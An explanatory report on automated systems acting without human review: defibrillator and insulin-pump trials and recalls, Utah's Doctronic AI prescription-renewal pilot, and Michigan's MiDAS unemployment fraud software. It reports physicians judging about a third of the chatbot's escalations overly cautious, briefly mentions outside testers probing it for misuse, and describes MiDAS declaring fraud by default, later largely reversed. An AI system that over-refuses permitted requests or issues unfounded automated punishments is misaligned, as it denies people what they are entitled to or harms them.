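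The FDA had discussed the minimum results with the researchers beforehand, and the required sensitivity was 85 percent. The alternative was worse, even though 85 percent may seem low for a system that acts alone. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by a comparable standard.

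Suppose 1,000 people have the disease, half of them see an ophthalmologist, and the ophthalmologists detect 73 percent of the cases they see. They would find 365 cases. The software misses about one case in eight, so it would find 872 if all 1,000 people had the test at their usual clinic. If only half had the test, it would find 436, which is still more than the ophthalmologists would.

The consequences of an error are also limited. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, who examines them before any treatment. Someone whose disease is missed should have another test a year later, although the software could miss the same damage for the same reason. Errors were rarer in the most serious cases. The system flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, an advanced form of the disease, and 47 of the 51 people whose disease threatened their sight, a group that included those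 with swelling visible only on a retinal scan.

This argument is weaker for patients who would otherwise have had a full eye examination. An ophthalmologist may notice diseases other than the one the system checks for. In the trial, the system did not flag six people with a sign of possible glaucoma, about two of whom probably had glaucoma. A patient who takes a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy could be worse off than one who sees an eye doctor every year.

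According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the system's results and says that more than 1,000 clinics use it. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 percent. Whether screening saves their sight depends on whether those who test positive are treated in time.

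### From accuracy to patients' health

Most of these studies compared the software's answers with those of experts on images that radiologists had already reported. The results show how many abnormal images the software would have cleared, but not how many of those patients would have come to harm, because the patients still had a radiologist's report. Errors also count equally however serious they are, so the cancer and the harmless shadow that the software missed in England are one error each.

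A correct answer can also leave a patient worse off. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. An accuracy study would count the software as correct for calling the X-ray normal, although a radiologist who knew the symptoms might have recommended the scan.

The benefits are just as uncertain. In a Singapore hospital study that Vasilev and colleagues include in their review, the AI's results were ready almost 14 hours before the radiologists' reports, on average. Earlier results help patients only if somebody acts on them sooner. Patients may also benefit if radiologists spend the time they save reading difficult images more carefully. But a radiologist who sees only difficult images may tire faster and gradually become less sure what a normal one looks like. Researchers who test software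 on old images cannot detect these effects on radiologists, because the radiologists' work never changed.

Software may also perform differently once a hospital connects it to live images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. The AI found more cancers than the first radiologist to read them. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold because the new images differed so much from the old ones.

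Once a system clears images alone, its misses become hard to find, because hospitals usually discover them when a second person reads the image. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. The sample would have to be large to catch rare errors. Suppose the software clears 10,000 X-rays a year and ten are abnormal. A random sample of 500 would include none of the ten in about 60 percent of years.

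## Trials of devices that treat patients automatically

Some medical devices treat patients without asking a doctor. Defibrillators have done so for decades, and insulin pumps now do too. Most of these devices follow simple, fixed rules, such as treating a heart once it has beaten at 200 beats a minute for 2.5 seconds, whereas the software that reads X-rays learned from examples. But researchers have tested how patients fare when these devices act in randomised trials, including one that compared different thresholds for acting.

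### External defibrillators

Many stations and gyms have an automated external defibrillator, or AED, on the wall. A rescuer attaches its pads to the chest of someone who has collapsed, and the device analyses the heart's electrical activity. In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers instead of pumping, and a shock may restore its rhythm. A shock does not help in asystole, when the heart has no electrical activity.

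On many automated external defibrillators, the rescuer has to press a button to deliver the shock. But most rescuers cannot interpret a heart rhythm, so the device determines whether a shock is needed, and the rescuer checks only that nobody is touching the patient.

In 1997 the American Heart Association set goals for how often an AED should respond correctly to each rhythm.

| Rhythm | Correct response | Goal |
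|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Above 90% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Above 99% |
| Asystole | No shock | Above 95% |
| Other rhythms that do not need a shock | No shock | Above 95% |

The association's 2005 guidelines left the goals unchanged, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a publisher for clinicians. A Philips manual shows that an industry standard uses the same specificity figures.

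The goals differ because the errors do different amounts of harm. A shock can send a normal heart into fibrillation, so an AED that shocks someone who has only fainted could kill them. A patient in asystole already has no heartbeat, so an unnecessary shock mainly interrupts chest compressions. If an AED misses fibrillation, it normally analyses the rhythm again after two minutes of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), so the shock is usually just delayed.

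Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system*, measured one AED against these goals. Paris firefighters had used it on 285 patients in cardiac arrest. The device missed 35 of 692 fibrillations (a sensitivity of 94.9 percent) and wrongly advised a shock in 10 of 1,720 analyses of other rhythms. Its overall accuracy was about 98 percent, so a rule requiring 99 percent accuracy before a machine could act would have excluded it.

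Such a rule would lead to more deaths, because waiting for an expert delays the shock. According to *Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, survival falls by 10 to 12 percent for every minute without a shock, or by 3 to 4 percent if the patient receives CPR. If a doctor read every rhythm perfectly but took five minutes to do it, survival would fall by 15 to 20 percent even with CPR. With the AED, about one in 20 patients in fibrillation gets the shock roughly two minutes late, and the rest get it at once.

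The Paris results provide little evidence about the most dangerous error, which is advising a shock for a normal rhythm. The AED never did this, but only 16 analyses involved a normal rhythm, so the true error rate could be as high as 17 percent. The researchers also excluded 362 of 3,506 analyses, including those where the reviewing doctors could not agree on the rhythm. The disputed cases were probably harder than average. The device's manufacturer employed at least one of the researchers.

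The study also shows that a second check can eliminate most false alarms. Compressions distort the signal, so most AEDs prompt rescuers to stop during analysis. The device in this study analyses the rhythm during compressions and prompts a pause only if it detects a rhythm that needs a shock. It then repeats the analysis on five seconds of clean signal. The first analysis raised 117 false alarms, and the second rejected all but three of them. But the second analysis also wrongly rejected six real fibrillations, and each unnecessary check typically interrupted compressions for ten seconds.

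### Implanted defibrillators that wait longer

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, or ICD, sits under the skin with a wire leading into the heart. It can treat a dangerously fast rhythm with a shock or a burst of rapid pulses called antitachycardia pacing. The patient may be asleep or driving, so nobody can approve the treatment at the time. A doctor decides in advance how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before the ICD acts.

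ICDs sometimes treat fast rhythms that are not dangerous, which doctors call inappropriate therapy. In the MADIT-RIT trial (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2012), Arthur Moss and colleagues tested whether more cautious settings would reduce it. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. All the patients were at high risk of a dangerous rhythm but had not yet had one.

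| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| Wait at 200–249 beats a minute | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Received inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Received appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
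| Died | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

Compared with the conventional setting, both cautious settings cut the risk of inappropriate therapy by more than three-quarters. The risk of death was 55 percent lower with the high-rate setting and 44 percent lower with the delayed setting, though the latter difference was not quite statistically significant.

Appropriate therapy, in which the ICD correctly identifies an abnormal rhythm and treats it, also fell. An accuracy study would have counted these treatments as successes, yet patients whose devices gave fewer of them did no worse. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), a summary of the trial, suggests that many of the slower abnormal rhythms stop by themselves. For these rhythms, the delay tested whether treatment was necessary. Treating them brings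 little benefit, and in the earlier formula a smaller benefit raises the threshold for treatment. Even a device that identified every rhythm perfectly would therefore have treated too many patients at the conventional setting.

It is less clear why fewer patients died. Most of the treatments the cautious settings avoided were pacing, not shocks, so the American College of Cardiology suggests that pacing may do harm as well. It calls the results "hypothesis generating". *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, a later analysis of the same patients by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, still described the cause as incompletely evaluated. Only 71 patients died in the whole trial, so the true reduction could be much smaller than 55 percent. The evidence that cautious settings prevent unnecessary treatment is much stronger.

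In an editorial quoted in *AHA*, Stuart's news report on the trial, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to favour "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy", though he accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms. This advice suits patients like those in the trial, who are usually well when the ICD detects a fast rhythm. It would be poor advice for an AED, because the patient has already collapsed.

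Earlier trials had already found that ICDs prevent deaths in high-risk patients. MADIT-RIT compared three ways for a device to act alone, so it cannot show whether a device should act alone, but it found that doctors' usual threshold was too low. Measuring how accurately the ICD identifies rhythms could not have revealed this.

### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and too much can cause severe hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the person may lose consciousness. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and software adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers.

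Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) led a six-month trial of one such system, Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care. They randomly assigned 112 patients to the closed loop and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic adjustment. The share of time that patients' glucose was in the target range rose from 61 to 71 percent in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59 percent in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Patients in the closed-loop group also spent 13 fewer minutes a day with low glucose.

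The system helped most while patients slept, when a sensor that only raised an alarm would have had to wake them. At 5 a.m., the typical closed-loop patient was in the target range 89 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the other patients.

No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because only seven of the 168 patients had had an episode in the year before the trial. In another trial that Brown and colleagues cite, a different closed-loop system improved time in range by 9.2 percentage points, but its users had five severe episodes. An improvement in average glucose does not guarantee that rare, serious errors have gone. One closed-loop patient in the Control-IQ trial developed ketoacidosis after the tube delivering insulin failed, which better software could not have prevented.

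Later results agree with the trial's main finding. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven randomised trials and found that Control-IQ added almost 12 percentage points to time in range. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* found a gain of more than 10 points among over 9,000 users. That analysis included only people who had used the system for 12 months, so it left out anyone who stopped earlier.

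Designers have limited what these systems can do. Control-IQ gives an automatic correction dose at most once an hour, and that dose is only 60 percent of what it calculates the patient needs. It also reduces or stops insulin when it predicts low glucose. Patients still enter their own meals. Regulators also limit who may use a pump. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MiniMed 780G* (2026), that pump is for people aged 7 to 80 who need at least eight units of insulin a day. A fixed dosing error would be a larger share of the daily dose for someone who needs less insulin.

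### Wrong readings and unsafe fallbacks

A closed-loop device depends on its sensor. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* describes Abbott sensors that gave falsely low glucose readings. By January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that about 3 million sensors were affected, or about one reported serious injury for every 3,500 sensors.

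These injuries can happen even without automatic treatment. The FDA explains that people who saw a falsely low reading might eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay their insulin. In those cases the sensor only supplied information and a person made the decision, but the person had no better information than a pump would have had. People can catch a wrong reading only if they have some independent reason to doubt it. A finger-prick test could have given them one, but patients in the Control-IQ trial rarely did these tests. The typical closed-loop patient tested about once every five days, and the typical patient in the other group about once every three.

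Software can also mishandle correct readings. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a defect in a newer version of Control-IQ. If the sensor lost its connection while glucose was high, the software could misjudge the trend across the gap and deliver too much or too little insulin. The recall covered 63 pumps, and Tandem told users to turn off automatic adjustment and continue their programmed doses. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025), a copy of an FDA record, lists 122,958 pumps with a later defect that could cause an unexpected correction dose when they were paired with a particular sensor.

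Brown and colleagues had encountered a similar problem during their trial. A software error could stop insulin for several hours or give a wrong dose when delivery restarted. They switched 33 patients to manual control for up to four weeks until Tandem corrected the software, and the error caused no serious adverse events. They could do this because the pump still worked without its automatic functions and the patients knew how to use it that way.

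A fallback that stops treatment until a person responds can itself be dangerous. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that some Tandem Mobi pumps raise false alarms about a blocked tube and then suspend insulin until the user responds, so a patient who sleeps through the alarm gets no insulin. By late October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries associated with the fault and no deaths. The FDA has also warned that some users of diabetes devices never received or heard alerts on their phones, which may have contributed to serious harm.

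An insulin pump can keep delivering insulin and still leave a patient unprotected. According to the FDA, Beta Bionics began correcting pumps in March 2026 that could switch to a basic mode after a delayed sensor reading. In that mode, the pump gave background insulin and the meal doses users requested, but unless the user entered a blood glucose reading, it didn't correct high glucose or reduce insulin when glucose was low. Whether a fallback mode is safe therefore depends on what happens to the patient while nobody responds.

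### What carries over to learned systems

All three devices do a narrow task, respond to a measurable signal, and treat conditions that can quickly cause harm if treatment is delayed. Designers can limit each shock or dose, and someone can usually take over if the device fails. The devices also measure the effect of their own actions. An insulin pump that gives slightly too much at 2 a.m. can reduce the dose a few minutes later, when the sensor shows glucose falling. Each error therefore does less harm, so each decision can be less accurate. Software that clears an X-ray gets no such feedback and may never have another chance to find a tumour it missed.

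Several of these safeguards would work equally well with learned systems. A dose limit protects the patient whether a formula or a neural network chose the dose. Researchers can also compare action thresholds for a learned system in a randomised trial, as Moss and colleagues did for ICDs.

It is harder to predict what a learned system will do in an unusual case, or to find out why it went wrong, than it is with conventional software. Hulleman, Blom and colleagues (2018), in *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator*, investigated an AED that had shocked a 47-year-old man by mistake. They linked the error to one setting. The device would treat a signal as weak as 0.08 millivolts as fibrillation, while other AEDs used a higher limit. An engineer can change such a number and work out which other rhythms the change affects. An error in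 a neural network may not be traceable to a single setting, and retraining the network to fix it could introduce others. The difference is one of degree, because conventional software can also fail in ways its designers did not foresee, as the insulin recalls show.

As of 2024, Didon and colleagues had found no evidence that any AED used machine learning to analyse rhythms during compressions, although researchers had studied it extensively. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* proposes a more limited role, in which a neural network removes the distortion caused by compressions before the AED decides whether to advise a shock. The network could still remove part of a real fibrillation or leave behind noise that resembles one. A second analysis during a short pause, like the one in the Paris AED, would catch some false alarms but not a fibrillation that the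 first analysis had missed.

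## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is running the closest thing to a real test of when software should move from flagging problems to acting on them. Doctronic's AI chatbot decides whether to renew patients' existing prescriptions. Under the plan, physicians first approve every renewal, then review renewals after the pharmacy receives them, and finally review only a small sample. In August 2026, about eight months after the pilot began, physicians were still approving every renewal. The state therefore has evidence about the quality of the chatbot's advice, but none yet about how patients fare when it acts alone.

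### How the software renews a prescription

State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules while a company tests a product, and it signed an agreement to do so with Doctronic in October 2025. For 12 months, with one possible extension, the state would not enforce its licensing rules against Doctronic's software, or against physicians for acting as the named prescriber on its renewals. Patients kept their right to sue. The pilot went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it in January.

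To request a renewal, a patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software searches Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs, for a more recent prescription. It then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and blood tests. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

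The software can renew only drugs on a list attached to the agreement. The original list had 192, including vitamins, inhalers, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. The software may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid painkiller. It must pass a request to a physician if the database shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the case falls outside its guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal.

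The agreement reduces physicians' review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When they review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal | Afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | Afterwards |

The software begins to act alone in phase two, by the definition given at the start. A physician who finds an unsafe renewal the next day can still phone the patient, so phase two keeps some of the protection of phase one. Phase three removes most of that protection because at least 90 percent of renewals go unreviewed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, however, describes Doctronic checking only 10 percent of cases in phase two. If that is now the plan, most patients' renewals would go unreviewed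 one phase earlier than the agreement provides.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that the software must reach. State officials have said they want to see consistent safety before phase two begins. Setting a required score in advance would make it easier to check whether the software has met that condition.

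### What happened to the 99 percent

Agreement in the pilot was lower than the 99.2 percent that Doctronic had reported for urgent care. In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both reported as percentages. For every 100 requests, they work out like this:

| What the AI did | What physicians thought | Requests |
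|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, but a second approved | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither approved | 2 |
| Passed the request to a physician | The physician agreed that this was appropriate | 19 |
| Passed the request to a physician | The physician thought the AI was overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician therefore agreed with the AI on about 85 percent of all requests. The published figures are higher because they cover only the AI's recommendations to renew and leave out the requests it passed on unnecessarily. The first physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommendations to renew, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97 percent of them.

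The 99 and 85 percent figures come from different tasks, so the first was a poor forecast of the second, and the drop does not mean that the software got worse. The urgent care study compared treatment plans, which can match even when the diagnoses differ. In the pilot, physicians had to decide whether they knew enough about a patient to continue a particular drug. A physician who wanted to see a recent blood test counted as disagreeing, even if the test might have shown that the renewal was fine.

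The 97 percent figure is also generous because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and approved about two-thirds of them. A second physician would probably also have questioned some of the renewals that the first had accepted. If two physicians each questioned 9 percent of renewals at random, more than 99 percent of renewals would be approved by at least one of them, but only 83 percent would be approved by both.

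All the reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic, which has an interest in moving to the next phase. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient on lisinopril never mentioned taking ibuprofen, as in the earlier example, the software and the physician would probably both approve the renewal, and the state would record an unsafe renewal as agreement. Physicians may also have accepted some recommendations because the software made them, in which case the true rate of agreement is lower still.

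According to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, because software shouldn't be expected to agree with physicians more often than physicians agree among themselves. To measure safety, though, an independent party would have to compare the decisions with patients' full medical records or track whether patients came to harm.

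The disagreements seem to have been mild. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page about the pilot, reports that Doctronic rated the disputed cases it had analysed in the early months as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a physician had approved every renewal up to then, so the lack of incidents is evidence about the software and physicians together.

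Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits would stop the software from dispensing controlled drugs.

### What 250 patients could prove

The rule of three gave a limit of 1.2 percent for 250 renewals without an error, but phase one would not establish a limit that low. If each of the 250 patients made one request and the AI recommended renewal for 72 percent of the requests, it would recommend only 180 renewals. If none of those were errors, the limit would be 1.7 percent. Software with a 1 percent error rate would make no errors in 180 renewals about one time in six.

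The number of drugs makes the problem harder. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, physicians would see only one or two patients per drug on average, and none for some drugs. If ten of the patients took a blood thinner and all ten renewals were correct, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26 percent. Further renewals for the same patients would add less evidence than renewals for new patients, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts".

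Phase two would be much more informative. If all 1,250 patients in the first two phases made one request each, the AI would recommend about 900 renewals. Finding no errors in those would put the error rate below about 0.33 percent. A service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year could still make up to 330 unsafe renewals at that rate, though most would probably do no harm.

The AI has recommended some renewals that neither physician approved. If the five-month results covered 250 patients, the most that phase one allows, with one request each, there were about five such cases among 180 recommended renewals. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 1 to 6 percent. Some of those five renewals may have been safe, since the physicians had asked for information that might have reassured them.

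A change to the software would weaken this evidence. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had judged 31 percent of the AI's escalations overly cautious. That would spare some patients a wait. But the additional approvals would be for requests that the current version escalates, which are likely to be riskier than average, like the additional X-rays that the looser setting cleared in the Dutch study. Physicians would therefore need to review the new version's decisions before it acted alone. The state seems to recognize this risk. It called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

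### The medical board asks the state to stop

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Board signed a letter on April 20, 2026 asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected to the risk to patients and to not being told about the agreement until after it took effect. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board, said members learned of the pilot from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

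The state refused the next day. Officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. They also pointed out that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time, and complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

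This is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it does not address the board's main worry, that the AI would eventually approve renewals without a physician. The state postponed that question until it had more data, and invited the board to help review the data.

The board's complaint about consultation was stronger. Officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. Physicians and pharmacists did remove some higher-risk drugs from the list, but they left in flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can itself cause dangerous ones. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards later raised concerns about heart-rhythm drugs, and the state decided to take flecainide off the list. If officials had consulted the boards earlier, they might have removed it before any patient could request it.

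Zach Boyd, who directs the AI policy office, had told Fierce Healthcare that the Department of Commerce "draws and redraws" the legal lines between what different professionals may do "all the time". The department has that experience, but deciding whether a particular drug is safe to renew without a physician also takes clinical knowledge. ABC News reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the pilot is a physician. The state has since formed a working group with the board.

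In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. It argued that agreement with physicians does not by itself establish safety, and that an evaluation should also look for problems the AI misses, drugs it wrongly refuses, and worse results for disadvantaged groups. The state could meet much of this demand during phase one by giving outside physicians the full records of patients whose renewals the AI had assessed. But it would need a later phase or a controlled trial to measure how often patients are harmed when no physician checks first.

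Other critics were more concerned about what would follow the pilot. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a system after regulators have accepted it. At Doctronic, Pavelle hopes to add injected drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the software has proved safe, and Oskowitz imagines it ordering tests and interpreting the results. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants AI to meet common standards before it practises, as human clinicians must. Utah has since named Mello to its advisory group on AI in health care.

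### Missing records and untaken medicine

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, considers whether the software should need access to a patient's medical record before renewing a drug. The pharmacy database lists the drugs a patient has collected but does not reliably show blood tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug.

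The office answered that people already renew prescriptions without this information. Physicians covering for a colleague often approve requests with little individual review, telehealth doctors rarely have a patient's earlier records, and Utah pharmacists can use only their own records to supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed. It would be odd to forbid software to do what people do routinely. But the office acknowledged that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and that missing records matter most for long-term conditions, the ones Doctronic's software handles.

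The office considered three policies. It could require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or provide a free telehealth appointment, encourage patients to accept one of these and record why if they declined, or change nothing. It chose encouragement, partly because a strict rule might exclude patients without a regular doctor. It cites an estimate that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But these patients could have used the free appointment, so the strict rule would have excluded only patients who could not or would not either share a record or attend the appointment.

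The office also argued that records would add little because the list already left out the drugs for which they mattered most, which is only partly true. The list leaves out warfarin and lithium, which need frequent blood tests. But it includes metformin, the office's own example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant, as well as lisinopril and levothyroxine, for which doctors also order regular tests.

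The best argument for the pilot is that running out of medicine harms patients. The office cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. That share of the deaths would be about 37,500, but Pavelle's examples include patients who cannot afford the drug, and faster renewals would not help them. The state does not yet have strong evidence that the pilot improves health.

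Patients may get much of the benefit without the software acting alone. In phase one, a patient can already request a renewal at midnight, in another language, without visiting a clinic. Letting the software act alone would save the physician time and remove the patient's wait for approval. Patients would gain very little from phase two if physicians approve most renewals within an hour, but some could run out of tablets if approval takes three days. The agreement includes the time from request to pharmacy as a measure only for phase three. Unless Doctronic records that time from the start, the state will not know how much letting the software act alone reduced the delay.

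The office also proposed stricter rules for drugs that had worried members of the medical and pharmacy boards:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before every renewal, and send any "yes" to a physician. Require current blood tests, a physician visit at about 90 days, and a physician's review twice a year after that |
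| Prednisone, a steroid, for long-term use | Require a physician visit at 60 days and every three months after that |
| Short courses of steroids | Do not let the AI renew them alone |
| Chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at 90 days |

Rules like these make more sense than giving the AI the same autonomy across the whole list. If 3 percent of the AI's renewals are wrong and physicians catch 60 percent of the errors, then by the earlier review rule, review is worthwhile when preventing the average error is worth more than the cost of about 56 reviews. That is almost certainly not true for vitamins, but it may well be true for blood thinners, because a wrong renewal can cause a fatal bleed.

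The memorandum also addressed liability. Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be liable for malpractice and limited each claim to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the limit lifted for renewals in the pilot. The state's slides list clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug among the improvements to the pilot.

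### The pilot in late 2026

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but in August Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it by then, or the state had kept full review for longer than the agreement required. An independent evaluation of Doctronic's data had begun. The pilot's original 12 months ended in October, but a December 1 blog post, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), describes it as still running under a state agreement, so the state has presumably extended the pilot.

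Utah has approved more pilots. One, from the company Legion, automates renewals of long-term psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies it by citing a shortage of mental health care that affects up to 500,000 residents. In October the state announced three others, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In two of them, August AI will renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Neither had started by October 8.

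The third, from Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can start a treatment. It assesses photographs of an adult's face and chooses from a fixed set of acne creams and other treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

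Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations, which again measures concordance. Even a perfect record on the first 100 patients would be consistent with an error rate of 3 percent. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream, since most errors would do little harm. But a dermatologist who examines a patient's face for acne might also notice a suspicious mole, and a count of wrong prescriptions would not include the moles the software missed.

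Utah has arranged for outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026) reports that University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health have agreed to test AI tools and report back. These evaluations could provide what Doctronic's first results lacked if the evaluators see patients' full records and publish the number of cases.

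In November the AI policy office published a draft law on clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic reports that the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed professional's assessment of each output before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards would not count, so phases two and three of Doctronic's pilot would not qualify. Software without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. Doctronic would not gain a permanent right to renew prescriptions without a physician under this draft, even if the pilot goes well.

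## Automated decisions in benefits, insurance and aviation

Physicians in Utah were still approving every Doctronic renewal in August 2026, but other organisations have already let software act on its findings. Four cases are well documented: a Michigan system that accused people of benefit fraud, a Medicare trial in which AI screens requests for treatment, a flight-control program involved in two airliner crashes, and another that has saved at least a dozen fighter pilots.

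### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to find and punish people who had claimed unemployment benefits dishonestly. A contractor had recommended the automation because "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which employees saw as too punitive. The federal judge in a later lawsuit, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, describes how the system worked (Lawson, 2020).

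MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not say which weeks the wages were for, the software spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. If someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other nine, MiDAS would count $400 in wages for every week, including the nine without work.

A mismatch like this was a good reason to question the claimant, and MiDAS did send a questionnaire. Many claimants got it through an online account, with a generic email that did not mention fraud. If a claimant did not reply within 10 or 14 days, MiDAS found intentional fraud by default. It also found fraud if the claimant's explanation was "I needed the money", even if the claimant had denied giving false information on purpose. It then demanded repayment and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.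 Claimants had 30 days to appeal before the agency began to collect, if necessary from their tax refunds and wages.

Michigan law counts an overpayment as fraud only if the claimant misled the agency intentionally, and MiDAS could not determine intent. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, did not answer a questionnaire, and the agency demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. The agency reversed the fraud finding in 2017, after Cahoo had filed for bankruptcy. Someone had opened Cahoo's online account 22 times before the decision, so Cahoo may have had a chance to reply, but an unanswered form is not evidence of fraud.

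The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

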